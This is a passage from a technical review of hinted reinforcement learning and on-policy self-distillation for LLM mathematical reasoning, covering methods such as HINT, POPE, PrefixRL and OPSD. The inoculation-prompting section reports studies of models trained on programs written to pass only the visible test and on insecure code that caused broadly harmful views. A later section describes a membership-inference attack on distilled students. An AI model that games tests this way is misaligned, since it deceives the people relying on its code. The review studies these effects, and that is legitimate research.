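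HINT instead uses a *meta-hint*, a single sentence that gives the key insight without any part of the answer, ideally in under 20 words. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is much larger than the models being trained, writes these sentences from the question and the answer. As in NuRL, the model gets a hint only after all its unhinted attempts fail. But HINT computes the gradient on the original question, without the hint, as Phan and colleagues did, so the model can't learn a rule that applies only when a hint is present.

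HINT also gives less weight to updates with low affinity. For each token, let ℓ be the log-ratio of its probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Affinity combines two quantities:

$$\text{Affinity} = \text{EUR}\cdot e^{-\text{UC}/\tau}$$

EUR is the share of total absolute advantage on tokens with |ℓ| at most δ. UC is the standard deviation of ℓ among those tokens, weighted by absolute advantage, and τ is δ/2. With δ = 0.2, affinity is 0.55 for an update with EUR = 0.9 and UC = 0.05, and 0.07 for one with EUR = 0.2 and UC = 0.1.

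Suppose the policy that generated the rollout had the hint in its input, but the updated policy is scored without it. Before the weights change, the sum of ℓ over the rollout is then exactly −ρ(y), the negative of the rollout's hint reliance. Low affinity in this case means that the hint made many tokens much more or less probable. But like per-token reliance, affinity can miss a leaked answer that changes only the last few tokens.

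The table gives average percentage accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, measured without hints. LUFFY mixes complete reference solutions into training. BREAD searches for a prefix length at which some rollouts succeed and others fail.

| Model | GRPO | LUFFY | BREAD | GRPO with meta-hints | HINT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.9 | 40.8 | 40.1 | 42.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.0 | 30.0 | 30.4 | 32.2 | 33.8 |
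| Llama3.1-8B | 10.6 | 11.9 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 12.8 |

(The paper prints 39.9 for BREAD on the 7B model, but its four scores average 40.1.)

GRPO with meta-hints beat the better of the two answer-hint methods, LUFFY and BREAD, by 1.3, 1.8 and 0.2 points on the three models. These gaps may not be due to hint content alone, because LUFFY and BREAD also use the reference text differently. Both matched or beat GRPO alone on all three models, so answer-hints helped less than meta-hints but did no harm on average. *QuestA* also reports that training with partial solutions improved success both on a single attempt and over several attempts.

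Besides the rise in training reward without a matching rise in accuracy, Wang and colleagues found that EUR fell to about 0.2 during training for the answer-hint methods but stayed much closer to GRPO's level for HINT. Hinted rollouts were also less varied with BREAD than with HINT, with an average entropy of 0.128 compared with 0.188.

The claim that answer hints cause shortcut learning is an interpretation of these results. A shortcut would raise reward while test accuracy stayed flat, but the same would happen if the hints made problems easy and the updates taught the model little. Low entropy may only mean that a partly finished solution has fewer sensible continuations. Testing the models with and without hints, both before and after training, would have given more direct evidence by showing whether training changed the gap in performance.

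The paper's case study is no more conclusive. The problem concerns two numbers, a and b, for which exactly 2,009 positive integers can't be written as ma + nb. The meta-hint is a question about how many integers can't be written that way, but the model had already used the formula for that count in its failed attempt. It failed because it chose 42 and 99, which share a factor of 3. The hint doesn't mention common factors, so the later success may have come from luck rather than the hint.

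### Too much information or unfamiliar text

Wang and colleagues' low EUR figures suggest another reason why detailed hints might fail. A reference solution usually comes from a person or another model, so the trained model may assign its text a low probability. Limits on policy change then restrict updates based on that text, and much of the signal is lost. A prefix from another source may also lead the model into states it would never reach by itself, which is how *Reuse your FLOPs* explained the weak transfer from Qwen prefixes to a Llama model. If this explanation is right, detailed hints fail because they contain more unfamiliar text, and rewriting the same steps in the model's own style would fix the problem.

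NuRL's results are hard to explain this way. The bare answer was the worst hint, although it adds very little text, and the explanations did badly although the model wrote them itself. Cues from o4-mini, whose wording should be less familiar, did better than self-written cues in five of the six comparisons, but they also sometimes revealed more. For a problem about chords of a circle, o4-mini supplied the formulas for the distance and the chord length, while the self-written cue contained only the instruction to relate the two. Revealing more can evidently help if the hint still leaves the model substantial reasoning to do. HiLL's conceptual hints also fit the view that content matters, though its reliance penalty would discourage unfamiliar text as well.

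HINT's results give the mismatch explanation little support either. Its reference solutions came from a Qwen model, so they should have suited the Qwen models better than Llama. Yet BREAD's gain over GRPO was 1.2 points on Llama and only 0.2 on Qwen2.5-7B. Meta-hints also came from the larger Qwen model and worked well, although each is a single sentence and so adds little text from another model. These are weak tests because the three models differ in many other ways.

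Mismatch can also be in the rollout rather than the hint. A bare answer is only a few familiar characters, but it can lead the model to skip straight to the result, which would be very improbable without the hint. Affinity can't distinguish this from a difference in style, because both make the rollout less probable without the hint. The two explanations differ only if the mismatch explanation is about wording.

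An experiment could separate the effects of content and wording by varying them independently. Each hard problem would have a piece of general advice and a partial solution of about the same length. The model in training would write one version of each hint, and a model from another family would write the other, with a check that both versions contain the same facts. The log-probability of each version under the trained model would confirm that one is more familiar. All four conditions should use the same loss and the same place in the prompt, on problems where the hints give similar success rates. Otherwise, advice might look better or worse only because it produced a different number of informative groups.

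If detailed hints fail because they reveal too much, partial solutions should lead to lower unhinted accuracy than advice, whichever model's wording is used. If they fail because the text is unfamiliar, partial solutions in the model's own wording should work about as well as its own advice, and the other model's advice should do worse than both. A fifth group, given only the final answer, would show how much damage a hint can do when it contains almost no text that could be unfamiliar.

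## When a skill learned with a hint carries over

A model trained with hints can learn to solve problems without them. Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts at each, with hints in half of the training prompts. When they tested it without hints, it solved more of these problems than a model trained on them without hints, and it did better on two mathematics competitions.

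Qu and colleagues' method, POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration), gives each problem one fixed prefix of its reference solution. They cut the solution at a few evenly spaced points, let the untrained model try to continue from each, and kept the shortest prefix that led to at least one success. If none did, they used a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. Each problem then appeared in training equally often with and without its prefix.

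The table gives percentage scores without hints. Pass@1 is the success rate per attempt, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. AIME and HMMT are the two competitions.

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.57 | 7.42 | 48.13 | 29.06 |
| Hard | 13.55 | 32.89 | 49.58 | 31.04 |
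| Hard, with POPE | 15.50 | 42.53 | 53.12 | 37.81 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.22 | 23.81 | 57.19 | 37.19 |
| Hard and 256 easy, with POPE | 14.32 | 38.93 | 58.75 | 38.12 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.24 | 25.12 | 61.88 | 37.03 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with POPE | 13.98 | 36.42 | 62.01 | 40.45 |

When the model trained only on hard problems, hints added 2 points to pass@1 and almost 10 to pass@16. This suggests that they mainly helped the model solve a wider range of problems. The difference in pass@1 was much larger when the training data also included 1,000 easy problems. Pass@1 on the hard set then fell to 2.24% without hints but stayed at 13.98% with them.

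Qu and colleagues attribute the fall to *ray interference*, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving a model on problems where it already earns reward while progress on the others stalls. They also trained the model on one hard problem paired with one easier problem. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while a hinted version of the hard problem sped it up. Before training, the model solved both easier problems at similar rates, so the benefit came from the content of the hinted problem and not just from its being easier.

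How the model used the prefix also mattered. Another run, which trained the model to imitate the same prefixes, each followed by one of the model's own successful completions, reached only 5.14% on the hard set.

The hard-set scores come from problems in the training data, so the model may have memorised some answers. The competition scores avoid this risk, but the gains there are smaller and less certain. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so POPE's gain of 3.5 points over training on hard problems alone is about one problem. With 1,000 easy problems mixed in, the gain was 0.1 points on AIME but 3.4 on HMMT.

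### From the hint back to the start

Qu and colleagues explain the improvement by dividing a solution into two parts. Suppose the model can reach the answer fairly often from some intermediate point, such as the point in the prime-factor problem where the solution has ruled out 2, 3, 5 and 7. An untrained model rarely reaches that point, so it gets almost no practice at finishing from it. The hint takes the model there directly, some attempts earn a reward, and the model learns to finish. After that, an attempt without the hint only has to reach the same point.

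If an unhinted attempt reaches this intermediate point with probability r and finishes from there with probability q, it succeeds with probability rq. With r = 0.02 and q = 0.05, the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, and 0.8% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. If hinted training raises q to 0.8 without changing r, unhinted success rises to 1.6%, and 12% of groups contain both. The successes in those groups reached the intermediate point without help, so training on them also raises r, which is why POPE needs the unhinted half of its training data.

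But if r is one in a million, even a perfect q gives no useful signal. Many hard problems may be like this, because the model would almost never write anything resembling the start of the reference solution. Qu and colleagues' explanation for how it could still learn is *backtracking*, the habit of returning to earlier steps.

A model that writes long reasoning rarely goes straight from the hint to the answer. In the prime-factor problem, it might go back to check that 3 never divides n² − n + 11, or restate the question and start over. It is then in much the same position as a model that never had the hint. If the attempt succeeds, the update reinforces what it wrote there. Over many attempts, the model learns to succeed from points closer and closer to the original problem. Qu and colleagues think this is why a fixed prefix is enough for POPE. AdaBack, which adjusts its prefixes during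 training, used models that write short answers and so have less chance to backtrack.

Backtracking also partly solves the problem of untrained opening steps. The prefix doesn't contribute to the gradient, but when the model restates or checks a step from the prefix, that text is part of its own rollout, so the update trains on it.

The update still trains those words with the hint in the input. They become more probable without the hint only if the model processes the two inputs similarly. Qu and colleagues suggest that this depends on the model's internal representations, which may be similar even when the texts are quite different. They didn't compare these representations directly, and they describe the account as a mental model without formal guarantees.

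### Forbidding the model to restate the hint

If backtracking connects the hinted and unhinted problems, discouraging it should weaken the transfer. Qu and colleagues tested this by changing POPE's instruction, which is normally to study the partial solution and complete it. They instead instructed the model to use the partial solution without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it, and to begin with the next step.

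After training with the modified instruction, the model did better on hinted problems and worse on unhinted ones. Anyone choosing between the two instructions by hinted success would have picked the one that led to less transfer. Because the same prefixes led to different amounts of transfer, it is hard to argue that hints always make a model dependent on them or never do.

One example suggests what transferred. The problem is to find the smallest upper bound on a sum of fractions made from positive numbers arranged in a circle. The hint describes this bound as the largest possible value of the sum and begins to construct an extreme case, in which each number is a fixed small multiple of the one before.

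Without the hint, the model trained with the usual instruction considered making some numbers much larger than their neighbours. The model trained with the modified instruction set all the numbers equal and then tried standard inequalities. Neither used the sequence from the hint. The general idea of looking for extreme cases seems to have carried over, but the specific construction didn't. This is only one problem, and the comparison depends on Qu and colleagues' judgement of the two solutions.

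The experiment supports the backtracking account but does not settle how the transfer works. The modified instruction forbids the model to copy the hint, check it or return to it later, and these may not matter equally. Copying a visible step takes little skill, whereas checking it is closer to what the model must do without a hint. A further run could let the model summarise the hint once but not check any of its steps. If the skill learned in that run transferred as well as it does with ordinary POPE, restating the hint would be enough for transfer.

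### Strategies the model keeps and drops

POPE's training includes unhinted problems, so its results combine transfer from hints with direct practice. The experiments on back-generalization in *Reuse your FLOPs* separate the two. As the results on prefix length showed, training only on problems with a prefix can improve accuracy on the same problems without one. (The papers aren't fully independent, because Amrith Setlur is a lead author of both.)

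The full version of PrefixRL also includes unprefixed problems. On 1,000 hard training problems, its unhinted accuracy ended 45 percentage points above the strongest baseline for a Llama model and 30 points above it for a Qwen model. The comparison gave each method the same amount of computation and counted the computation used to find the reference solutions.

To see what the model learns from prefixes, the researchers trained it on prefixes of a single solution to one hard problem, and did the same for a second problem. Each prefix covered more than 40% of the solution. They counted how often keywords indicating particular strategies appeared in the prefixes, in the model's continuations and in the early part of its unhinted attempts.

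For one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which states when a list of numbers can be the number of connections at each point in a network. At first, nearly 90% of the model's continuations used the theorem. This share fell steadily during training, although the prefixes stayed the same, while the share using a different result, "Dirichlet Theorem", rose from under 2%. The model's attempts without hints changed in the same way.

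Reinforcement learning seems to have reduced the model's use of the Erdős–Gallai theorem, a strategy that the hint recommended but that earned less reward. A model that had only learned to follow the hint would have kept using it. Training could reduce its use because the model wrote several continuations of each prefix, and some earned more reward than others. Imitating the reference solution would have reinforced the weaker strategy.

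The changes in unhinted attempts are more surprising, since this training never included the problem without a prefix. For the other problem, more than 90% of the prefixes lacked the chosen keyword, yet its frequency in hinted and unhinted attempts still rose and fell together. Keywords are a crude measure, because whether a model names a theorem may not show whether it used it. Two problems are also too few to show how common this pattern is.

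### A solved problem as the hint

Another experiment used a complete solution to a different problem as the hint. The two problems look unrelated but have a similar structure. In one, a league has 16 teams in one division and 14 in the other, and each team has played everyone in its own division. The task is to find how many games each team must play in total for all the teams to have played the same number. In the other, there are 300 people, none of whom has more than k − 1 friends. The task is to find the smallest k for which it might be impossible to add friendships until everyone has exactly k friends.

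Both problems are about networks in which each point must have the same number of connections. The points are teams or people, and the connections are games or friendships. In the league problem, for example, counting the games between divisions from either side must give the same total, so 16(k − 15) = 14(k − 13), which gives k = 29.

The researchers trained the model on the league problem, with the friendship problem and its solution included in the input. The reward depended only on the answer to the league problem. After training, the model had a 63% chance of solving the league problem at least once in four attempts, and a 60% chance of doing so for the friendship problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the league problem alone reached 18% on the league problem and transferred little to the friendship problem.

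Swapping the roles of the two problems gave a similar result. When the solved example was an unrelated geometry problem, the model did about as well as with ordinary training, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gains.

The 60% is striking because the model never earned a reward for solving the friendship problem. But the problem's solution was in the input throughout training, so the model might have memorised it. To check, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to that solution after training. It had barely risen, while the model assigned much higher probability to a different correct solution of its own.

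This rules out memorising the solution word for word, but not memorising the answer, 151. The model may have written 151 while discussing the solved example in successful attempts, and the update would then have reinforced it. A few answer tokens would hardly affect the probability of a long solution. Per-token hint reliance has the same weakness. Asking the same question about 400 people would be a better test, because a memorised 151 would then be wrong.

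### Why separate learning would prevent transfer

Suppose a policy were a table with a separate row of next-token probabilities for every possible text so far. Training on one row would change nothing in the others. If the hint is in the prompt, hinted and unhinted attempts would never share a row, because their texts begin with different prompts. Hinted training therefore couldn't affect unhinted success, and the dot product between the gradients of hinted and unhinted success would be zero.

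The one exception is when the prefix sits where the model's own answer would be, because an unhinted attempt can reach the same row by writing the prefix word for word. Training could then raise q, the chance of finishing from that row, but it couldn't change r, the chance of reaching it. "Reuse your FLOPs" calls this explanation *stitching* because the model joins a newly learned ending to an opening it could already write.

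According to the paper, stitching probably doesn't explain all of back-generalization, because in the strategy experiment the model's behavior changed early in unhinted attempts, at points where it had received no training. Such changes can occur in a neural network because its weights are shared, but they couldn't occur in a lookup table.

This objection applies mainly to the simplest version of stitching. Qu and colleagues also rely on shared weights to connect similar situations, and an appendix to "Reuse your FLOPs" presents, as speculation, much the same idea about backtracking. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the gain comes from better endings and how much from better openings. Measuring r and q separately before and after training only on prefixed problems would help settle this. If r stayed the same while unhinted success rose, stitching would be enough to explain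 the gain.

The model uses the same weights with and without the hint, so what it learns with the hint can carry over when the hint is removed. That could be the skill or the habit of skipping the work, as in the toy example of copying.

### The same best policy by a different route

"Reuse your FLOPs" proves that any policy that maximises PrefixRL's combined objective, which counts success both with and without prefixes, also maximises success without them. The proof assumes that the reference solutions are correct and that a single policy could write them all.

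For the proof, take 1,000 problems, each with three prefixed versions, as in the paper's main experiments. A policy that always writes the reference solution succeeds on all 1,000. It also succeeds on the 3,000 prefixed versions, because it continues each prefix in the same way. The highest possible total is therefore 4,000, and a policy can reach it only by succeeding every time on every version, including the 1,000 without a prefix.

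The same reasoning gives a bound for policies that fall short of the maximum. Let w be the share of training prompts that include a hint, a the average success rate over all of them, and p the unhinted success rate. Hinted prompts can contribute at most w to the average, so

$$p \ge \frac{a-w}{1-w}$$

With w = 0.75, a policy that averages 90% success must succeed at least 60% of the time without a hint. With POPE's equal mix, the same average requires at least 80%. But at w = 0.75, a policy that always succeeds with a prefix and never without one would still average 75%.

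Training can also stall at such a policy, far from the maximum, because groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail provide no training signal. The theorem describes the best policies but doesn't guarantee that training will find one. According to the paper, the combined objective also has a different gradient from ordinary reinforcement learning, so training may take a different path even if the best policies are the same.

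The theorem also does not distinguish skill from memory. The policy in its second assumption only reproduces a solution to each training problem and may be useless on any other. The assumptions themselves are doubtful for POPE. Qu and colleagues note that their model may be unable to produce the human-written solutions, and that the theory behind such methods usually ignores interference between problems.

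### When the prompt asks for the behaviour

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to keep an unwanted behaviour from carrying over from training to testing. The training prompts include an instruction that asks for the behaviour, and the test prompts leave that instruction out. The experiments described here used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given responses, so they are only an analogy for reinforcement learning with hints.

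In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on simple mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish without them.

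Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general habits less. This is consistent with how gradients work in imitation training. If the model gives a training token probability p, the gradient on that token's logit is 1 − p. If the instruction raises the probability of starting in Spanish from 1% to 95%, the gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.05, while the gradient for using capitals stays about the same.

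GRPO could also make a model better at factoring without making it more likely to choose to factor without the hint. Suppose a hint tells the model to factor an expression and all eight rollouts do so, some successfully and some not. Because the eight advantages add up to zero, the choice to factor gets no net credit, although factoring correctly still does.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on four tasks in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. In one task, every training example was a Python program written to pass the one test in the prompt and fail on other inputs. Models trained with instructions asking for such programs later wrote fewer of them, and more correct programs, than a model trained without the instructions. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so merely changing the prompt between training and testing wasn't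 enough to get the full benefit.

Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of five comparisons, instructions that produced more of it tended to prevent it better after training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. By analogy, the more a hint raises the probability of a solution, the less of that solution may carry over, which is the idea behind Xia and colleagues' penalty on hint reliance. In the fifth comparison, however, which used a Qwen model on the Python task, none of the instructions caused cheating before training, yet they reduced it afterwards. Wichers and colleagues think the model, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, ignored them at first.

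Inoculation doesn't erase the behaviour either. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can make a model express harmful views on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this effect, but some other prompts could still bring it out. The models also continued to write insecure code without the instruction, possibly because the instruction described malice in general rather than insecure code.

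The main difference from hinted training is that GPT-4.1 could already write Spanish when asked, so the instruction only affected when it used that ability. A model that fails a problem 128 times can't solve it just because the prompt asks it to. The Python task is closer to learning a new skill. With two of the four instructions, the Qwen model wrote correct programs more often than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those examples, and these skills carried over even though much of the cheating didn't.

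## When only the teacher sees the reference solution

Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors, and a note on the wall says which. A teacher that knows the answer goes straight to the prize without reading the note. To a student that doesn't know where the prize is, the teacher seems to pick either door with equal chance. A student that copies this behaviour guesses, and wins half the time. It could win every time by reading the note, but the teacher never demonstrates this.

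Letting the student act and having the teacher correct it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the student initially reads the note in 10% of its attempts and guesses in the rest, so it wins 55% of the time. After the student reads the note, the teacher's advice is helpful because the advice always matches the note. But the teacher assigns zero probability to reading the note in the first place. A student that learns to match the teacher therefore stops reading, and its success rate falls to 50%. Training on reward alone would have encouraged reading.

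The *imitation gap* arises when a student copies a teacher that acts on information the student lacks. Such imitation averages over the hidden information and can produce provably poor policies. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of research up to August 2026, traces this result to Weihs and colleagues (2021).

The gap doesn't always appear. *Learning by Cheating* (2019) trained a self-driving car in two stages. A teacher agent learned to drive with access to the exact layout of the scene, then a student agent with only a camera learned to imitate it. Robert and Qader explain that this worked because the student could infer the layout from the image. They conclude that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it at test time.

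Mathematics falls somewhere in between. The solution follows from the problem, so the student can in principle reconstruct it, but only by doing the work that the teacher skips.

### One model in both roles

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) introduced *on-policy self-distillation* (OPSD), in which one language model acts as both student and teacher. The student receives only the problem x and writes an attempt y of up to 1,024 tokens. The teacher is a copy of the model with its original weights, and its prompt contains the problem, the reference solution r and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way.

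The teacher writes nothing. It processes the student's attempt and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The student does the same without the reference. Let q be the teacher's distribution and p the student's. The loss is the average KL divergence between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_v q(v \mid x, r, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{q(v \mid x, r, y_{<t})}{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

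This direction, with the teacher's probabilities in front of the logarithm, is the *forward* KL. Only the student's weights change, and the gradient on the student's logit for token v is p(v) − q(v). If the student gives "factor" a probability of 2% and the teacher gives it 40%, the gradient is −0.38, so the update makes the student more likely to write it. (The log-ratio is similar to hint reliance, but here it scores attempts that the model wrote without the hint.)

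Every position provides a signal even when the attempt fails, so groups in which every attempt fails are no longer an obstacle. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, within 100 steps more than half of GRPO's batches had no variation in reward. Robert and Qader report that OPSD raised this model's score on AIME 2025 from 36.7% to 43.9% at its best checkpoint and 41.1% at the end of training.

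Zhao and colleagues also cap each token's contribution to the loss, because a few stylistic tokens otherwise dominate it. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that this cap can reverse the update, so theory about matching the teacher describes only the uncapped loss. Suppose the student gives two words 50% each, while the teacher gives them 80% and 20%. The first word contributes 0.8 log 1.6 = 0.38 to the loss. If the cap is 0.05, this term is constant and has no gradient. The remaining term, 0.2 log(0.2/p), falls as p, the student's probability for the second word, rises, so the update moves the student away from the teacher. In Hossain and colleagues' measurements, a cap of 0.05 removed at least 94% of the total from terms where the teacher's probability was higher than the student's.

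### The best a student can do without the reference

Fix a problem and the text so far, and suppose that reference r has probability P(r). Let q_r be the teacher's distribution when it has that reference, and let q̄ be the average of these distributions over all references. The student has only one distribution, p, for all of them. To find its best choice, split the logarithm in the loss:

$$\log\frac{q_r(v)}{p(v)} = \log\frac{q_r(v)}{\bar q(v)} + \log\frac{\bar q(v)}{p(v)}$$

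The last term doesn't depend on r, so averaging over references replaces q_r with q̄ in front of it. The average loss is then

$$\sum_r P(r)\,\mathrm{KL}(q_r \,\|\, p) = \sum_r P(r)\,\mathrm{KL}(q_r \,\|\, \bar q) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p)$$

The student can affect only the second term, so it minimizes the loss by matching the teacher's average (p = q̄), which makes that term zero. The remaining loss is the first term, the *mutual information* between the next token and the reference, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other.

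For example, suppose a problem has two equally likely references. With one, the teacher always writes "factor" next, and with the other it always writes "substitute". Averaged over the two references, the teacher gives each word a probability of 50%. A student that matches this average has a loss of ln(1/0.5), or about 0.69 nats (units of natural logarithm), with either reference. If the student instead gave "factor" 90% and "substitute" 10%, its loss would be 0.11 with the first reference and 2.30 with the second, which averages 1.20.

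The leftover loss can be harmless. If factoring and substituting both solve the problem, a student that picks one at random and sticks with it will succeed. In the two-door example, the leftover loss is the same 0.69 but a random choice fails half the time, so we can't tell from the size of the loss whether it is harmful.

A teacher can solve a task every time and still teach the student nothing. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a task in which a response is a string of T bits and is correct only if all the bits are the same. The student writes random bits, so with T = 10 it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher is given the last bit of the student's attempt and predicts that bit at every position, so it would always succeed if it wrote its own response. But the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever bits the student has written before it, so the teacher's average prediction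 is 50% for each. The student already predicts 50% for each, so it learns nothing, even though repeating the first bit would solve the task.

### One reference for each problem

The derivation assumes that the student can't infer which reference the teacher has. A training set usually pairs each problem with one fixed reference, so a student that recognises the problem can also predict the reference.

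Suppose the two-word example now has 1,000 training problems, with solutions that factor for half of them and solutions that substitute for the rest. A student that treats the problems alike and gives each word a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69. The gradient on the "factor" logit is −0.5 for the first half of the problems and +0.5 for the second half, so the updates cancel. But if the student can tell the problems apart by some irrelevant detail, such as a number in the question, the updates no longer have to cancel. The loss then falls towards zero as the student memorises which word goes with which problem, which doesn't help it solve new problems.

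*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same decomposition to explain why OPSD can improve a model and then damage it. The paper splits the gradient for each problem into a part that moves the student towards the average teacher and a deviation specific to that problem's reference. The deviations average to zero, but their size doesn't shrink as the student improves. Early in training, the first part is larger and the student learns general skills. Later, the deviations dominate and push the student to encode links between problems and their references.

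They tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that takes images as well as text. The trained model began to mention a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt. In one attempt, it assumed that a sample had nine values because the reference solution used nine, then noted that the reference didn't match its own calculation. The number of such mentions rose throughout 100 training steps, while validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The divergence between teacher and student dropped briefly, then stayed near its initial level. When the teacher was a different model with no privileged information, the divergence fell steadily.

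These results clearly show *leakage*, in which the teacher passes on behaviour that depends on privileged information the student lacks. They are weaker evidence of memorisation. At 256 problems per step, 100 steps cover at most 25,600 of the roughly 123,000 training problems, so most problems probably came up at most once. Memorising a problem's reference lowers the training loss only if that problem comes up again. Successful memorisation should also have reduced the divergence, which barely changed.

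The phrase "reference solution" can leak without any memorisation, because a teacher with any reference in its prompt is more likely to write it. Suppose every reference raises the phrase's probability from 0 to 5%. The average teacher also gives it 5%, so this leakage is part of the student's target, and a student that matches the average perfectly will write the phrase too. The phrase adds nothing to the mutual information, which measures only differences between references.

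Yang, Qin and colleagues propose a method, RLSD, in which the reward alone determines whether a token's probability goes up or down, and the teacher adjusts only the size of the change. RLSD averaged 56.2% on five benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for GRPO, 52.5% for OPSD and 51.5% before training. But the teacher's adjustment was at most 10% per token, and it fell to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. That is a small change to produce a 2.3-point lead over GRPO, so repeated runs would be valuable. OPSD also used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's, which may have contributed to its decline.

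Leakage doesn't grow in every setting. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) counted how many attempts leaked privileged information on TauBench, a tool-use benchmark, and found no increase during training.

### Traces of individual training records

A more sensitive test is whether someone can tell which records a student was trained on. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied 15 students in mathematics, medicine and programming whose teachers had access to reference answers. An attacker was given 1,024 problems with their references, half of them from the training set, and had to decide for each one whether the student had been trained on it.

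The attacker samples eight attempts from the student with both the problem and the reference in the prompt. The attacker then removes the reference and computes each token's probability under the student and under eight comparison models trained on other data. Tokens with a higher probability under the student than under every comparison model suggest that the record was in the student's training data.

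Lu and colleagues measure their attack by AUROC, the chance that a random record from the training set scores higher than a random one from outside it, where guessing gives 0.5. Their attack averaged 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the strongest earlier method on each student. Existing attacks reached 0.826 when applied to the same student-written attempts, so most of the improvement came from examining that text.

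For one mathematics student, the probability of the reference answer gave an AUROC of only 0.516, and the student gave only 7% of the tokens in its attempts a higher probability than every comparison model did. Training left a trace of individual records without making the student reproduce the references. The test doesn't show whether that trace came from the reference or simply from training on the problem. Comparing students trained on the same problems with different references would distinguish these explanations.

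### Averaging over several views

If the trouble comes from a particular reference, the teacher could use more than one version of it. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *One Teacher, Many Views*, first showed how much the choice of reference matters by keeping the problem and the student's attempt fixed and swapping one correct solution for another. In one example, the teacher's five most probable next tokens under each solution had only one token in common.

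MCPD hides different parts of the reference in several copies of the teacher's prompt and averages the resulting distributions to get the student's target. Suppose two of four copies reveal that the next step is a substitution, and the teacher gives "substitute" a probability of 90% with those copies and 10% with the other two. The student's target is then 50%. By the derivation above, a student trained on one random partial copy at a time would reach exactly the same target.

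In 80.4% of 500 problems, averaging four views made the target depend less on which solution the teacher had. The teacher's mean entropy was almost unchanged, so the averaging didn't simply make it less certain. Saadi and Wang also report consistent accuracy gains over OPSD in mathematics and science. But all four views come from one reference. If a problem has only that reference in training, the student can still memorise the averaged target. The target also keeps whatever the views share, including the teacher's tendency to mention a reference.

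### Losing the habit of checking

A model with the solution in its prompt has little need to write "wait" or "maybe". *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) studied this effect in *thinking models*, which write long reasoning before they answer. It measured how often their reasoning reached a fork, a point where the reasoning could change direction. The more of the solution the teacher saw, the fewer forks there were. Responses from models that answer directly hardly changed.

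The teacher also gave self-correction words lower probabilities than the student did, even in attempts where the correction led to the right answer. As in the example of the note on the wall, copying the teacher discourages a step that makes up for missing information. If the student would write "wait" 30% of the time and the teacher 5%, the gradient lowers the student's probability of writing it, whether or not the check that follows is useful.

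Robert and Qader report that privileged information has reduced the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms. They also describe an experiment in which self-distillation made Qwen3-8B slightly more reliable but able to solve fewer problems. Its success rate per attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, while its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

The form of the teacher's context affects how much the student reasons. In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026), students reasoned at greater length during training and reached the best accuracy when the teacher's context included the model's own thinking. Removing that thinking shortened the student's reasoning towards zero, and using an expert's solution instead made the effect stronger. The prompt asked for the thinking process, so the example in the context seems to have mattered more than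 the instruction.

It is less clear that suppressed checking causes the fall in accuracy. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found that every type of reference they tried lowered the probability of words such as "wait" and "check" in Qwen3-1.7B. This happened both in a training set-up that improved the model and in one that made it worse. When they relaxed the loss on those words, the trained model used them about as often as before.

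The two set-ups differed in the student's attempts. Qwen3 models can answer directly or think first. With the same problems and references, training on short, direct attempts improved accuracy, while training on long attempts with thinking reduced it. The result also held for a second model, SmolLM3-3B. However, several things changed together, including how much of the attempt the loss covered. It covered the first 1,024 tokens, which is all of a direct attempt but only the opening of a long one.

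### What the reference adds

Zhang and colleagues paired each of 5,319 problems with six versions of its reference, from the bare answer to the complete reasoning, and trained students on a subset of them. They also included an unusual control, a teacher with no reference, which still differs from the student because it is in thinking mode while the student answers directly. The table shows how many percentage points Qwen3-1.7B gained when tested with thinking on. The first column of gains covers similar problems after 100 steps, and the second is the average over three competitions after 50 steps.

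| What the teacher has | Similar problems | Competitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reference | 1.80 | 4.07 |
| The answer to another problem | 1.67 | 4.14 |
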